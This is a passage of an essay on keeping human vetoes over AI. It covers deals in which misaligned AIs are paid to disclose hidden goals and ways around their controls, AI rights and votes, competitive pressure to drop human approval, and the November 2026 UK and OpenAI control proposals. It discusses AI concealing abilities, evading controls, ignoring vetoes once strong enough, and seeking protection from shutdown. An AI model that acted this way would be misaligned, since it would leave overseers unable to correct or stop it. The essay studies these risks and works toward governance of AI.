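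In these deals, people are the stronger party and the AI is in the small state's position. Once the AI has revealed its goals, the developer could use the information and refuse to give the AI what it promised. The AI normally forgets a negotiation when it ends, while the developer keeps a record. Developers also sometimes tell models false things, so an AI might suspect that the offer was a test. Redwood Research regards the difficulty of making believable promises as the main obstacle.

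The foundation is meant to help with this. Its trustees would represent the AI, which cannot sign contracts itself, so the AI would have to trust them more than it trusts the company. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors the simpler solution of choosing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, a developer might pay for a report of a security flaw as soon as its engineers confirmed it.

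Such a deal could make a human veto more effective, because people would learn about hidden abilities and ways around their controls. It would help much less against an AI that was already strong enough to take what it wanted.

### Rights and votes for AI

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might sell people a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power. Each trade would benefit both sides, and over time the expected gains from further trade would be worth more than a fight.

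They do not think a right against arbitrary shutdown would work by itself. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. A contract not to disempower each other would not be enough either, because nobody would be left to sue over a serious breach.

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better at every task, it might gain by concentrating its limited computing power on the tasks where its lead was greatest and paying people to do the rest. Mohseni replies that this gives human work some value, but not necessarily enough for people to live on. An AI could also use its earnings to buy robots and power plants, and so become less dependent on people.

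Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. This reverses the usual idea of a human veto by giving the AI a voice. The reasoning, which resembles Grieco's account of weaker European states, is that a party with an effective say in an institution has less reason to fight it from outside.

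Votes would be difficult to allocate, however, because AI systems can multiply quickly. If a country with 10 million human voters gave votes to one million AIs, and their number doubled four times, the AIs would have 16 million votes. People could fix the AIs' share of the votes at the start, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recommends for a growing state, and keep a veto over any increase. But once the AIs were strong enough to ignore the constitution, that veto, like any other, would work only if they still complied with it.

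### The cost of waiting for people

Human vetoes slow AI down, and the delays matter more as AI does more work. If an agent can finish in an hour what used to take a team a week, waiting a day for approval wastes most of the advantage. Reviewers may also block useful actions because they do not understand them. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning about voting rules suggests requiring approval where a mistake would be very harmful and leaving the AI free where delay would do more harm than a mistake.

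Competition makes it harder for a developer to accept the drawbacks of human vetoes. Suppose two developers each earn 5 if both keep the vetoes, but only 3 if both drop them, because accidents become more common. If only one drops them, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. Each developer does better by dropping them, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3.

The developers could avoid this if each promised to keep the vetoes as long as the other did. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that a set of such conditional promises can have the same effect as a joint commitment. Each developer would need a way to check that the other was complying, since a developer that secretly broke its promise would get 7.

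Governments may face similar pressure during a conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that decision-makers who feel threatened may give AI systems riskier powers, and that replacing people with AI may remove requirements for human approval. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence. If it is right, people would be most likely to give up their vetoes during a conflict, when a mistake could do the most damage.

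### The British and OpenAI proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British government and OpenAI separately called for people to remain in control of AI, but neither proposal contains a complete veto.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree on four AI "guardrails" in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

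The right to "step in" comes closest to a veto. But the announcement does not say who would hold it, whether a developer would have to obey, or whether stepping in could mean shutting a system down. Independent experts could check whether developers were managing the risks, but the announcement gives them no power to stop a project.

It is also unclear whether people could exercise a veto over more powerful AI. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for stronger AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

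OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, concerns superintelligence, or AI that is much more capable than people. It gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far AI can surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

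This would work like a veto over further development if someone had the authority to reject a developer's evidence. But according to Constantin, the proposal does not specify who would check compliance, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. If developers judged their own safeguards, the public would have no veto. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

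A limit on AI capability could keep human vetoes useful even if the AI were the stronger party. Reviewers would be more likely to understand an AI that was only somewhat more capable than they were, and the AI would have more reason to avoid a conflict. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capability because sudden shifts in power make bargains hard to keep.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits based on this measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Mohseni's warning about concealment applies to any limit that depends only on a capability score. OpenAI's plan partly avoids this problem because its first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

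Both proposals need the agreement of parties that might prefer not to be bound. OpenAI argues that shared rules would stop cautious developers from falling behind, but a developer that expects to lead has less reason to accept those rules. The G20 decides by consensus, so any member could prevent the Manchester Compact from including a binding right to stop AI systems.
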